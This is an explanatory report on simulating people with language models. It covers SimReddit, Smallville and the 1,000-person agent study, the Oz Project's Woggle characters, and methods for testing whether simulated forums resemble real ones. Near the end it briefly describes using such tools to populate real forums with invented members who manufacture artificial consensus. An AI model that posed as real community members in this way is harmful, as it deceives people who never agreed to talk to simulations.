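# Generative agents and social simulacra: simulating people with language models

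## What generative agents and social simulacra are

A generative agent is a simulated person whose words and actions come from a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Social simulacra are a related technique for designing online communities. A designer describes a planned community, and a language model fills it with invented members, posts and replies for the designer to inspect. Both terms come from human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use computers and how to design for them. A simulacrum is a simulated thing, and HCI researchers use the word for both a populated forum and a single character.

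Three Stanford studies with the computer scientist Joon Sung Park as first author set the pattern for this work. In *Social Simulacra*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2022) built SimReddit, a tool that populates a planned Reddit discussion group with invented members, a thousand by default. They tested it by regenerating 50 existing groups from the groups' stated goals and rules, and by having 16 designers use it on their own plans.

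A year later, *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) placed 25 characters in Smallville, a cartoon town in the style of *The Sims*, and ran the town for two days of game time. The software recorded what happened to each character, and 100 people ranked the characters' answers to interview questions by how believable they were.

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) moved from simulating invented people to simulating real ones. They collected two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans, had a model answer surveys and take part in experiments in each person's place, and compared its answers with the person's own.

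### How a language model continues text

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ to wₙ are the tokens so far and wₙ₊₁ is the next one. To generate text, a program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Because each draw is random, the same opening can lead to different endings. SimReddit uses this to let a designer press a button and see another way the same forum might turn out.

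A prompt is the text given to a language model. Park and colleagues gave GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind SimReddit, the bare prompt "Write an original social media post:" and in one case got back a question about the pros and cons of a career in web development. They note that running a prompt like this many times yields mostly generic life updates and advertisements. The obvious way to simulate a thousand different people is to put their differences in the prompt.

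A model can use only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines this window in *Context windows* as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself. It compares the window to working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text used in training. Running a model does not retrain it, so something that happened to a simulated person ten minutes ago affects the next output only if some trace of it is in the window.

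In 2022, the context window was so small that SimReddit dropped the earliest posts of a long thread to make room for the rest. Windows are much larger now, and Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* lists a million tokens for that 2026 model. But according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*, models perform worse the more text they have to process, an effect researchers call "context rot". Someone therefore still has to choose which text to include.

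### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in books, news articles, computer code and forum threads. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain why a text predictor might be good at simulating people. They use a short story that the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed, in which Linda hopes that her ex-colleague David will recommend her for a senior post, but David wants the post himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story well, they argue, a model has to represent what Linda and David each believe and want. Similarly, predicting the next post on a web forum means simulating its members, including their goals and writing styles.

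Next, in post-training, developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" so that helpful and accurate responses become more likely and harmful ones less likely. The result, which this report calls an instruction-tuned model, is what people talk to when they use a chatbot.

The second stage both helps and hinders simulation. An instruction-tuned model follows requests, but its politeness can carry over into the characters it plays. Smallville ran on a version of ChatGPT, and Park and colleagues noticed a wife who often opened conversations with her husband with a formal greeting, which they suspected was a result of instruction tuning. Shanahan and colleagues point out that training to curb toxic output can also dampen a model's creativity. Sometimes researchers need the toxic output itself. A designer who wants to know what trolls will do to a new forum has little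 use for a model that only produces well-behaved users.

The two kinds of model also need different prompts. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) uses both kinds to simulate the human side of a conversation. The base model receives the dialogue so far as plain text, ending with the label of the person who speaks next. The program stops the model when it begins a new turn, because it would otherwise continue into the next speaker's lines. The instruction-tuned model, which developers have trained to be the assistant, instead receives a request to continue as the human user and to output only that user's next utterance.

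### Persona prompts

A persona prompt is a description of a person, placed in the model's input so that the output fits that person. The persona prompts in SimReddit are short. One, for a planned forum on psychotherapy, introduces Layla Li as a college student studying to be a social worker, lists kinds of comments she does not make, such as trolling, and states that Layla posted the following headline. The prompt ends with an opening HTML tag, the kind that encloses text on a web page. GPT-3 completed it with a cheerful recommendation of therapy and the closing tag, where the program stops.

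This prompt is an unfinished document, not an instruction to be Layla, and a plausible way to finish it is with something such a student would post. More generally, Shanahan and colleagues write that if a model has generalized well from its training data, the most plausible continuation matches what we would expect of someone who fits the description.

A one-line description leaves nearly everything about Layla open, and the model fills the gap from patterns in its training text. When the person is real, this can badly misrepresent them. Park, Zou and colleagues designed their 2024 agents partly to avoid reducing people to demographic stereotypes. Every time they asked an agent a question, the prompt included the person's entire interview transcript, 6,491 words on average, and an instruction to imitate the person.

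Other researchers use a more structured description. The template in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) has separate fields for a person's values, verbal quirks, style of expression, usual message length and background. The prompt also includes a history of the person's behaviour, the current conversation, and an instruction to reason briefly about what the person would say before predicting the next message.

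### Why a prompt alone fails over time

A persona prompt can be enough for one post or one answer. The trouble starts when a character has to get through a day.

Park and colleagues use the example of Klaus Mueller, a student writing a research paper, to illustrate why the town of Smallville needed more than a model and some biographies. If a program repeatedly gives the model Klaus's background and the current time and asks what he should do now, the model might have him eat lunch at 12:00, again at 12:30, and again at 1:00. Park and colleagues don't report how often this kind of repetition happened.

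Each of the three answers is sensible on its own, since students do eat at 12:30. But the prompt doesn't include the fact that this student has already eaten, so even a more capable model would not reliably solve the problem.

To fix this, the model in Smallville first writes a plan for Klaus's whole day, and the software stores it for use in later prompts. Klaus then has lunch at noon, works on his paper in the library at 1:00 and takes a walk in the park at 3:00.

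In this report, a scaffold is the software around a model that stores records, chooses which of them enter the prompt, and turns the output into action, such as moving a small figure across a map to the library. In 2023 the scaffold had to be selective because the full record of a character's experiences did not fit in the model's context window. Park and colleagues add that the full record can also distract the model. Their scaffold centres on a memory stream, a time-stamped list in plain language of everything an agent has observed, inferred and planned, with further steps for reflection and planning built on top. Park described the diagram of this architecture as the team's main technical contribution, according to *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

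Other systems are simpler. SimReddit uses a chain of prompts and simulates its members only within their threads. The agents of 2024 are closer to SimReddit than their name suggests. Each consists of a transcript, an instruction and, for experiments with several steps, short notes on the earlier steps. The term "generative agent" therefore covers quite different designs, and results from one do not necessarily apply to another.

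### Three aims, and the evidence each one needs

People build these simulations for different reasons, and it is easy to take evidence that serves one purpose as evidence for another.

Social simulacra are meant as a design prototype. Park and colleagues say they do not aim to predict what will happen in a community, and they compare their tool with early prototypes such as a hand-drawn interface or a block of wood that stands in for a handheld device. The tool succeeds if designers learn something from it and change their plans. For example, one simulated forum for international affairs filled up with Russian trolls, which its designer had not planned for. Seeing this can be useful even if no real troll ever writes those particular posts. It would be much less useful if the generated behaviour bore no relation to what people do online, so a prototype has to be somewhat plausible, but it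 does not have to be accurate about any particular person.

Smallville had a different goal, which was to create believable characters. Believability is how much a character's behaviour seems to an observer like that of a living individual, and designers of game characters pursued it long before language models existed. In the 2023 study, observers watched a replay of a character's life and then ranked several sets of answers to the same questions by how believable they were. Klaus Mueller, a student in Smallville, is fictional, so his answers can't be checked against those of a real person. A high ranking shows that one version of Klaus seems more lifelike than another, but it doesn't show whether any actual student would behave that way.

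Accurate prediction of a real person demands more. Here the researcher needs the person's own answers, and needs them twice, because people are not consistent. Park, Zou and colleagues asked their participants to repeat the surveys and experiments after two weeks, and used this test-retest agreement as the yardstick:

normalized accuracy = (agent's agreement with the person) ÷ (person's agreement with themselves two weeks later)

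A value of 1 means that the agent predicts the person's answers as well as the person repeats them. The best-known figure from the 2024 study, 85 per cent, is a ratio of this kind. The agents matched about 69 per cent of people's answers, and people repeated about 81 per cent of their own; dividing the first number by the second gives 85 per cent. Readers can easily mistake this ratio for the share of answers that the agents got right.

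Readers can also mistake the figure for evidence that an agent could pass for the person in conversation. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a research programme for AI "personality clones", points out that the figure concerns recorded answers to questionnaires and tasks. Nobody, let alone a spouse or an old friend, talked with an agent and tried to tell it from the person. An agent that does well on the survey could fail that test within a minute, and one that is charming in conversation could still get the survey badly wrong.

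### Software, or model and prompt?

An engineer would naturally say that a simulation's characters come from the scaffold around the language model. The 2023 experiment partly supports this. Park and colleagues kept the same model but cut off its access to reflections, then plans, then observations, and found that the answers became less believable with each removal.

The rival view is that the character comes from the model and its prompt, and that the scaffold mostly determines what the prompt contains. Simulator theory, a view from internet forums that treats a language model as a general simulator of text-producing processes, is close to this view. Marks and colleagues similarly distinguish a model from the characters it simulates, and they count even the helpful Assistant as one of those characters.

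Recent evidence complicates the second answer, because the model and the prompt can favor different behavior. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stopped 40 stories partway through and had six models play the characters from there. At 3,846 points where a character made a choice with consequences, they reran the same model without the persona, keeping only the character's name, location and factual memories. On about three in four choices, the model's default already fit the persona. The persona demonstrably changed the outcome on fewer than one in five. Where the two differed, the model tended to hold back when the character as written would have pressed on.

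These proportions depend on a coarse scale. A judge model sorted every action into one of five grades of forcefulness, so two quite different actions could count as the same choice. Even so, the result casts doubt on the assumption that a well-described character will act as described.

It also does not show that scaffolds are unimportant, because Zhang and colleagues varied the model and the persona but kept the surrounding software fixed. The Smallville experiment varied the software around a single model. Neither experiment alone can show how much of a character like Klaus comes from the software and how much from the model and its prompt.

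## Believable characters before language models

Smallville aimed for believable characters, a goal decades older than the language model it used. Around 1990 the computer scientist Joseph Bates led the Oz Project at Carnegie Mellon University, which wanted people to take part in stories instead of only watching them. A participant might insult the villain or wander off, so the characters had to act without a script.

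In *The Role of Emotion in Believable Agents* (1994), Bates set out what a believable character needs. A believable character, in his sense, is one that gives the illusion of life, so that the audience can suspend disbelief, not one that is honest or reliable. Bates took the idea from the arts, especially from Disney's animators. He quotes a book by two of them, Frank Thomas and Ollie Johnston, that describes "drawings that appear to think and make decisions and act of their own volition".

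### Why Disney and not problem-solving AI

Most AI researchers who studied agents judged them by how well they could accomplish a task. Bates's doctoral student Bryan Loyall thought this was the wrong measure for a character. In *Believable Agents* (1997), he points out that intelligence would ruin Elmer Fudd, the cartoon hunter.

Loyall also separates believability from realism. Thomas and Johnston said that if they had drawn real deer in *Bambi*, there would have been so little room for acting that nobody would have believed in the deer as characters. Instead, they drew what people imagine a deer looks like and gave it a personality to match. The flying carpet in *Aladdin* has no eyes, limbs or head, yet audiences still see moods and motives in it.

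Loyall studied the writings of animators, actors and playwrights to find out what a character needs. Personality comes first, meaning all the details of behaviour, thought and emotion that define an individual. He takes seriously the animators' rule that no two characters should do anything the same way, even walk. Characters also need emotions, relationships, the capacity to change, and the ability to act without a prompt from outside. Thomas and Johnston write that Disney's animators discovered this last need through a scene in which a dog looked into the camera and snorted. Until then, Disney's characters had only thought in reaction to something that happened to them.

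Other requirements never occur to a playwright because human actors meet them automatically. The builder of an agent has to program them, including the abilities to talk while walking and to notice a speeding car.

The Oz group wanted the artist to stay in charge. Its text in the archive of Ars Electronica, a festival of electronic art, describes the interactive system as the artist's "emissary", making decisions during the interaction that an artist would normally make with care. The group also called for agents with a broad range of abilities, even if each ability was shallow. A post on Grand Text Auto (2005), a blog about games and digital fiction, later defended the same position against AI researchers who assumed that an accurate model of human thinking would give them a believable character with little extra work.

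### Building Wolf

The group's best-known characters are the Woggles, which it first showed at an AI conference's art exhibition in 1992. A Woggle is an egg-shaped blob with two eyes that can jump, squash and stretch. Three of them acted on their own: Wolf, an aggressive show-off; Shrimp, who is timid; and Bear, who is big and protective. A visitor steered a fourth with a mouse.

Loyall and his colleagues wrote Wolf's mind in Hap, a programming language that Loyall designed for characters. A goal in Hap is only a name, such as "amuse self", sometimes with details attached. The goal's meaning comes entirely from the behaviours that an author writes for it, since the software cannot reason about what the name means. Each behaviour is a set of steps, and a step can be a bodily action, a small computation or a further goal.

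While Wolf runs, the program keeps a tree of everything he is currently pursuing. It repeatedly picks a step at the tip of a branch, with priority to the more urgent ones, and executes it. If the step is a goal, the program has to find a behaviour for it:

1. It rules out any behaviour that has already failed for this goal.
2. It rules out any behaviour whose precondition, a test that the author wrote, is false at that moment.
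3. Among the rest, it prefers those that the author marked as more specific, and it breaks ties at random.

If a behaviour fails, the program tries another, and when none is left, the goal fails. Authors can also add tests that keep a character from looking oblivious. Loyall imagines a woman searching her purse for the key to a locked door. If someone opens the door from inside, a success test ends the search. If her nephew snatches the purse, a context condition makes her give up on the key and knock.

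Much of this resembles software for controlling robots, and Loyall says that Hap is closest to two systems of that kind, but authors use Hap for a different purpose. He describes a mother of five, modelled on the sitcom character Roseanne, whose goal is to stop a fight. A conventional programmer would work out which ways of stopping it are effective and when, but Loyall's author has her yell at the children because that is what she does, whether or not it works. He wants authors to write even behaviours that always fail if they are true to the character.

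Wolf's game of follow-the-leader shows how finely authors could set such things. He approaches another Woggle, greets it and jumps away, which in this world is an invitation to play. If the other Woggle doesn't respond within 15 seconds, he gives up. Otherwise he leads for 45 seconds, glancing back to check that it is keeping up. The more aggressive he feels towards his follower, the longer he waits between glances, from one second when calm to ten when most hostile. An angry Wolf therefore tends to leave his playmate behind, and if it doesn't catch up in time, he blames it for spoiling the game.

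### Wolf's emotions in numbers

That blame is an input to Em, the emotion system that Scott Neal Reilly built for the group. *Building Emotional Characters for Interactive Drama*, a paper from the project, justifies the system by noting that readers call unemotional characters in novels "flat". The group expected unemotional computer characters to seem flat too.

Em derives emotions from goals, following in part a psychological theory by Ortony, Clore and Collins. The character's author gives a goal a number for its emotional importance. The character feels happiness of that intensity if the goal succeeds and sadness if it fails. It feels fear when it thinks an important goal is likely to fail. It also feels gratitude when it credits someone else for a success, and anger when it blames someone for a failure.

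Each emotion then fades by about one point per second. When a character has two emotions of the same kind, with intensities i and j, Em combines them as

combined intensity = log₂(2ⁱ + 2ʲ)

so two emotions of intensity 6 make one of intensity 7, not 12. Loyall preferred this formula because authors could predict its results. An emotion of intensity 7 lasts about seven seconds, however it came about.

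Characters don't always show what they feel, so a further set of rules turns emotions into styles of acting. Wolf's rules play down sadness and turn fear into aggression. Suppose he is calm when the visitor's Woggle threatens him. His goal of not being threatened has an importance of 5, so the threat produces anger and sadness of 5. His separate goal of not being hurt has an importance of 3 and produces fear of 3. The table shows the result of applying Loyall's rules to these values. In the last step, Wolf keeps his strongest style and cuts the others to a third.

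| Style of acting | Wolf's rule | Result | After the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | happiness | 0 | 0 |
| Glum | sadness − 3 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Alarmed | fear − 2, or all of it if above 7 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Aggressive | anger or (fear − 1), whichever is larger | 5 | 5 |

Wolf mopes only when glumness reaches 3, and he runs away only when alarm exceeds 3, so he does neither. He can start threatening the visitor back only while his anger is above 3, and it fades to that level in about two seconds. If he hasn't started by then, he drops the idea and does something else.

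Wolf responds differently if Bear makes the threat. Wolf's designers fixed his aggression towards Bear at zero, because Bear intimidates him, and had him bully the smaller Shrimp instead. They wrote this behavior into the code, rather than training Wolf to do it, because they thought a character like him would act that way.

### What it cost to write him

All this took a great deal of writing. Wolf has 20 permanent top-level goals, nine of which only watch for events such as greetings and threats. Loyall lists about 35 main behaviours that make Wolf act and says there are a great many more beneath them. Blinking alone takes three behaviours. Recognizing a threat takes four, because the program receives only positions and movements, and someone has to specify that three quick moves inside another Woggle's personal space count as menacing. Wolf's creators also specified 49 pairs of activities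 that it must not do at the same time.

In four minutes of play, Wolf worked through 5,042 goals, actions and computations without speaking. Speech would have required still more code. *Behavior-based Language Generation for Believable Agents* (Loyall and Bates, 1995) extended Hap to produce language, using a grammar that also had to be written by hand.

Thirteen faculty members, graduate students and staff built the Woggles and their world, according to an exhibition text in the archive of SIGGRAPH, the computer graphics organization. The team's fields included robotics, drama and writing as well as AI. The figure includes work on the graphics and the simulated world, so it overstates the labour that went into the three minds. The three creatures could play, fight, sulk and sleep in a landscape small enough to fit on one screen.

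Loyall accepted this cost on principle. He wanted artists to control the details directly, as animators do, whereas some researchers hoped that rich behaviour would emerge from simple rules. In one of his thesis's guidelines, he warns that generality is bad for believability, even though it is good computer science. As evidence that the approach worked, he cites a public exhibition of the characters, which he says shows "a certain level of believability".

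### Other ways to write a character

Most commercial games used simpler methods. A finite-state machine gives a character a set of states, such as patrolling or attacking, and rules for moving between them. A behaviour tree arranges the character's choices in a hierarchy that the program checks from the top. Park and colleagues wrote in 2023 that such rule-based methods were still the dominant approach, and that games such as *Mass Effect* and *The Sims* used them for basic social interaction.

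In *The Sims*, much of the information that guides characters is stored in objects such as furniture. Designers specify which needs each object satisfies, and a character left alone goes to whichever object best serves its needs at that moment. This makes new objects easy to add, but the characters have little long-term purpose. Grand Text Auto (2008) calls them "micro-managed" and "attention-deficit", in contrast to the Oz characters, whose short-term behaviour could serve long-term goals.

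Cognitive architectures came from the study of the mind. The psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell pioneered them as general frameworks for all of thought, and his group's system, Soar, became the basis for several simulated people. Soar Quakebot played a first-person shooter, and TacAir-Soar flew aircraft in simulated combat for training. As Park and colleagues describe them, these agents had short-term and long-term memories made of symbols and ran in a loop of perceiving, planning and acting. On each pass, they matched the situation against action procedures that people had written. A simulated pilot could apply its knowledge robustly, but it could not invent a manoeuvre that no procedure covered.

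*Façade* is the most direct descendant of Oz. Michael Mateas, a member of the Oz group, described its design in *Interactive Drama, Art and Artificial Intelligence* (2002), a thesis that Bates co-supervised. According to its abstract, reproduced in the ELMCIP electronic literature database under *believable agents*, researchers had worked a good deal on believable agents but comparatively little on how to fit their moment-to-moment behaviour into a larger plot. In *Façade*, the player visits a couple whose marriage is falling apart and can type anything to them. Mateas and Andrew Stern programmed the couple in ABL (A Behavior Language), which builds on Hap and adds joint goals so that two characters can carry out one piece of behaviour together. Mateas and Stern wrote all of the couple's dialogue in advance, along with rules that sort whatever the player types into a limited number of meanings.

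*Prom Week*, a 2012 game about high-school students in the week before their prom, runs on a system called Comme il Faut, which reduces the work of writing each character separately. Its developers wrote social rules that apply to every character, such as how a shared enemy affects two people's willingness to be friends. The program adds up the weights of the rules relevant to a situation and uses the totals to decide what one student wants to do to another and how the other responds. The developers could then add a student by specifying only traits and relationships, but they still had to write the rules and the scenes in which the students act out the result.

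Machine learning offered a way to avoid writing behaviour by hand. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a score, produced superhuman players of *StarCraft* and *Dota 2*. Park and colleagues point out that these successes came mostly in adversarial games where the score is easy to define. It is much harder to define a score for how convincingly a character behaves as a neighbour.

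### What the 2023 design kept and what it replaced

Park and colleagues place their agents in this history. They describe believable agents as providing an illusion of life and appearing to act of their own volition, which is close to Thomas and Johnston's description of Disney's drawings. They also measured success by believability, but had human raters judge it in a controlled comparison.

Generative agents take their loop of perceiving, planning and acting from cognitive architectures such as Soar, along with long-term memory, which became the memory stream in Smallville. Oz contributed little to either. Hap does not plan in the usual sense, since it only expands behaviours that an author has already written, and according to the SIGGRAPH text, a Woggle has no complete internal model of its world. The lasting effect of an encounter is a change in how much one Woggle likes another.

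Park and colleagues used a language model to generate the behaviour that people had always written by hand. They gave each of their 25 characters one paragraph of description, whereas Wolf's creators had written dozens of behaviours for him. They write that a designer who wanted a Valentine's Day party in a traditional game would have to script tens of characters. In Smallville, they told one character that she wanted to throw a party, and other characters heard about it and came.

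"Generative Agents: Interactive Simulacra of Human Behavior" argues that hand-written behaviour cannot cover everything that might happen in an open world. The history above largely supports this claim, although the paper was also proposing a replacement. It acknowledges that many developers had stopped looking for one because they considered the old methods cumbersome but good enough for existing games.

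### How much of Oz is left

The most obvious thing Smallville lacks is an emotion model like Em. Its characters have no anger value that rises when they are insulted and fades over the next few seconds. Each memory has an importance score, but the software uses it to help choose which memories to retrieve, not to set how the character feels about them.

An agent may not need an explicit emotion system to be believable. Loyall required that a character appear to have emotions and express them in its own way, and a language model can write an angry reply without storing a value for anger. He also knew of researchers who expected emotions to emerge from the rest of an agent's design. His group built an explicit system because it gave artists control.

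That control is the bigger loss. If Wolf bullies Shrimp, his authors can find the rule responsible and change it. When a wife in Smallville greeted her husband too formally, Park and colleagues could only suspect that the model's training was the cause. The same habit can turn up in any character that runs on the model, which breaks the animators' rule about individuality. Smallville's designers made artistic choices when they wrote 25 short biographies, but they left it to the model to produce the gestures and turns of phrase in which Loyall thought personality was found. They also counted it as a success when unscripted social behaviour emerged, whereas Loyall had designed Hap so that authors would not have to rely on emergence.

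The two groups of researchers also want believability for different reasons. Oz characters are caricatures, and the lesson of *Bambi* is that a character can be more convincing because it is less accurate. Park and colleagues want believable "proxies" of human behaviour, which might populate a prototype social platform or help test a social science theory. Accuracy matters for those uses, and a standard from animation does not measure it.

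## Generating a whole community from prompts

Thirteen people built the Woggles and their small world, whereas a designer using SimReddit can fill a forum with a thousand members by writing only the forum's goal, its rules and about ten short descriptions of people. This is enough partly because the characters do not have to last beyond a plausible post or reply, and the designer cares more about the forum than about any single member.

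Designers need such a tool because they usually can't see how a community will behave until it exists. Turing Post, an AI newsletter, points out in its history of this research that designers can test whether a button works before launch but can't easily test how thousands of people will treat one another. They usually test prototypes with a small group of recruits, but Park and colleagues object that many problems appear only at a larger scale.

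Suppose a support forum has one rule, "be kind". Ten volunteers who know they are helping with a test will probably follow it. Among ten thousand strangers, some will advertise, some will pick fights, and others will sincerely disagree about whether blunt advice is unkind. The designer finds out that the rule is too vague only after real members have been harmed. Recruiting thousands of people for an earlier test is hard because the forum is still empty.

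### From ten personas to a thread

SimReddit chains prompts together, so the output of one becomes part of the next. The first prompt contains the designer's seed personas, and GPT-3 adds similar new ones to the list. The program repeats this step until it has 1,000 personas. The choice of seeds therefore matters a lot, since ten descriptions of similar students would probably lead GPT-3 to generate more students like them.

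A persona is barely more than a name and a phrase, as with Layla Li, the social-work student whose unfinished prompt appeared earlier. That prompt ends with an HTML span tag. SimReddit puts the forum's topic and rules in the tag's title attribute, which usually supplies the label that appears when a reader hovers over part of a web page.

The labels in a page's code usually describe the text they enclose, so the text the model generates next should sound like Layla and fit the title. The program uses the closing tag to end her post, because a base model would not otherwise reliably stop after one.

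This odd format suits the base model that Park and colleagues chose, the original "davinci" engine of GPT-3 from June 2020.

The program generates replies to Layla's post in the same way, adding the conversation so far to the prompt. It randomly determines whether to add another reply, using a randomly drawn probability of around 0.65, and stops after about eight replies. Half the time, a new persona writes the reply. Otherwise, someone already in the thread replies again, so Layla may come back to answer a sceptic.

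These numbers produce mostly short conversations. If the chance were exactly 0.65 every time, including for the first reply, a post would receive about 1.8 replies on average, and only about 3 per cent of posts would reach eight. The draw also doesn't depend on what anybody wrote, so an insult and a polite question are equally likely to get replies in SimReddit, whereas on a real forum the insult may attract fifty and the question none.

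A more serious limit is that SimReddit's thousand members remember nothing from one thread to the next. If Layla quarrels with someone on Monday's thread, she meets them as a stranger on Tuesday's. She can't hold a grudge, earn a reputation or learn the local customs, which all help turn a collection of conversations into a community. The characters in Smallville, a later simulation, had a persistent memory.

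### Why the trolls are welcome

GPT-3's training data included a lot of hostile writing from the internet, so it can write as a troll as easily as it can write as Layla. Park and colleagues consider this a feature, though chatbot developers normally treat it as a defect to remove.

This complicates the choice of model for anyone repeating the method today. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine more recent models write replies to real messages on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Toxicity was consistently among the features that best separated the models' replies from human ones. If a simulated forum is too civil, its designer would miss the problems they are looking for.

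Some researchers have responded by choosing a model without the usual restraints. *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) describes COSMOS, a simulator for testing moderation that runs on an "uncensored" open-source model so that toxic conversation can develop. Using such a model makes hostility possible, but it doesn't ensure that hostility appears as often as it would on a real forum or comes from the same sorts of people.

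### WhatIf and Multiverse

Once SimReddit has filled a forum, the designer can use WhatIf to intervene in a conversation, for example by adding a troll's reply or a moderator's warning, and see how the other users respond. Multiverse, the button mentioned earlier, generates the forum again without changing the design.

A single WhatIf result doesn't show that an intervention works. If a thread turns nasty, the designer inserts a warning, and the next three replies are calm, the warning may have worked, but the thread might also have calmed down without it on another run. To check, the designer would also need something like Multiverse to generate many runs with the warning and many without.

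In *From Plausible to Causal*, Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that simulated prototypes can map plausible outcomes but can't yet show that a rule or a moderator's action causes one. They propose using paired runs to test for causes, and illustrate this with a hypothetical bot that answers the first uncivil message in a thread. In their example, 30 per cent of threads escalate to severe harassment without the bot and 8 per cent with it.

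Call these two rates p₁ and p₀. The first quantity they calculate is the probability of necessity, which here means the chance that a thread that escalated without the bot would have stayed civil with it:

PN = 1 − p₀/p₁ = 1 − 0.08/0.30 ≈ 0.73

The second is the probability of sufficiency. Among threads that stayed civil with the bot, it gives the share that would have escalated if the bot had been absent:

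PS = 1 − (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) = 1 − 0.70/0.92 ≈ 0.24

So the bot's absence would explain most of the escalations, but most of the civil threads would have been civil without the bot. A moderator reviewing one ugly incident cares about the first number, while someone deciding whether to install the bot everywhere should consider both.

The formulas assume that the bot never makes a thread worse. That may be wrong, since some people will find an automated plea for kindness patronising and become angrier, and the formulas then give only lower bounds. Both rates describe the simulated forum. They are informative about a real one only if its members would respond to the bot in a similar way, which rerunning the simulation can't establish. COSMOS already produces the pairs that such a calculation needs by running each simulation a second time with moderation added and everything else equal.

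### Telling generated threads from real ones

Park and colleagues regenerated 50 Reddit groups, all created after GPT-3's release, so the model could not have memorized their conversations. Participants saw pairs of threads, one real and one generated, and tried to tell which was which. On average they got 41 per cent of the pairs wrong.

Guessing would have produced 50 per cent, so people could tell the difference, but only slightly. If we assume that they either recognized the generated thread or guessed blindly, they recognized it in 18 per cent of pairs and guessed in the rest. That is a strong result for a model from 2020 with one-line personas. But it applies only to single threads, and people who read one thread at a time can't notice how similar the threads are to each other.

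The closest later experiment got almost the same figure with newer models. For *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B replace every comment in Reddit conversations from December 2023. They kept the original reply pattern and the approximate length of each comment, and used no personas. In 1,205 judgements, 203 participants mistook the generated conversation for the human one 39 per cent of the time, more often with Llama (44 per cent) than with GPT-4o (34 per cent).

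In their 2022 study, Park and colleagues used real Reddit threads, and the 41 per cent refers to those. They had crowdworkers write comments as an additional baseline. Bouleimen and colleagues mistakenly describe the 2022 study as comparing GPT-3 with crowdworkers' comments, and present their own as the first of its kind to use real Reddit conversations.

The later experiment gave its models the structure of a real conversation, which should have helped, but no descriptions of the speakers, so the similar figures don't show that models failed to improve between 2020 and 2024. The participants' observations are more informative. Of the 58 who were best at the task, most mentioned style, such as writing that was too polished or too polite. Others noticed that the generated users agreed with one another too much and told few personal stories.

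Software is better than people at detecting generated replies. Pagan and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to separate human replies from generated ones. With the standard set-up, it was right at least 85 per cent of the time for every model. After the researchers tried to make the replies more human, it was still right 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Base models were harder to detect than instruction-tuned ones, which supports SimReddit's use of a base model. Adding a description of the person did not make replies more realistic and sometimes made them easier to detect.

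Personas could still be useful to SimReddit despite that last finding. Pagan and colleagues wanted each reply to pass for a particular user's, whereas SimReddit uses personas mainly to make a thousand members differ from one another.

The best evidence on whole sets of threads comes from *ThreadBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which compared real Reddit discussions with the output of two later simulators, OASIS and SynthPAI. It used 12 measures, including repeated phrases, variation in comment length, disagreement and the depth of replies. A simulator passed a measure if 150 of its threads did not differ detectably from 150 real ones. Two batches of real threads, compared in the same way, passed about 94 per cent of the time. OASIS and SynthPAI passed at most two of the 12 measures in any subject area, and often none.

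Yet people were fairly easy to fool. By majority vote, annotators failed to pick out the real thread in 61 per cent of pairs for OASIS and 59 per cent for SynthPAI. (They could answer that they couldn't tell, so these figures are not comparable with SimReddit's 41 per cent.) In one simulated discussion of a sign-in problem, commenters repeatedly point out that it worked yesterday and blame the app. The real commenters suggest different workarounds, and one tells the others to buy their own subscription.

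Yu and colleagues did not test SimReddit, so its score on their test is unknown. But their results are a good reason not to treat SimReddit's 41 per cent as evidence that the generated communities as a whole resembled the real ones.

They also built a system that does much better. It passes on 58 to 100 per cent of the measures with two recent models, though only 17 to 42 per cent with the older GPT-4o mini. The system plans each discussion from a real thread, including all the comments. This is reasonable for imitating Reddit, but the designer of a new forum has no such thread to supply.

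### What designers could do with it

Park and colleagues report that the 16 designers who tried SimReddit were able to refine their designs after seeing them populated. This is the most direct evidence for the technique, because its purpose is to help designers do this.

The study can't show that the revised designs were better, because the designers were working on plans and had no real members' behaviour to compare with the simulation. Park and colleagues also discuss false negatives, which are problems that don't appear in the simulation but do appear in real life. I would worry more about these than about false alarms. A false alarm might lead a designer to add an unnecessary rule, but a designer who sees no problems in the simulation could launch a forum without enough moderators.

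Park and colleagues also report that the generated behaviour shifts appropriately when the designer changes the design. But behaviour can differ greatly between platforms with similar designs, which is some reason for caution about how far design determines it. Moltbook, a live platform that opened in January 2026, copies Reddit's layout but has AI agents as its members. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared five Moltbook communities with Reddit communities on the same topics. The most active 1 per cent of authors wrote 48 per cent of the content on Moltbook and 13.5 per cent on Reddit, and the agents' language was emotionally flatter. Moltbook's agents have many different owners and prompts, so the comparison does not test SimReddit.

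The 2022 paper discusses two ethical risks that arise because the technique works. The first is that a program that writes convincing members for an imaginary forum could also write them for a real one, where nobody has agreed to talk to invented people. Bouleimen and colleagues share this concern and warn that such accounts could create an artificial consensus. The second is that well-meaning designers might consult simulated members instead of the people who will have to live with the design, because simulated members are cheaper and quicker to reach.

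## How memory, reflection and planning drive a character

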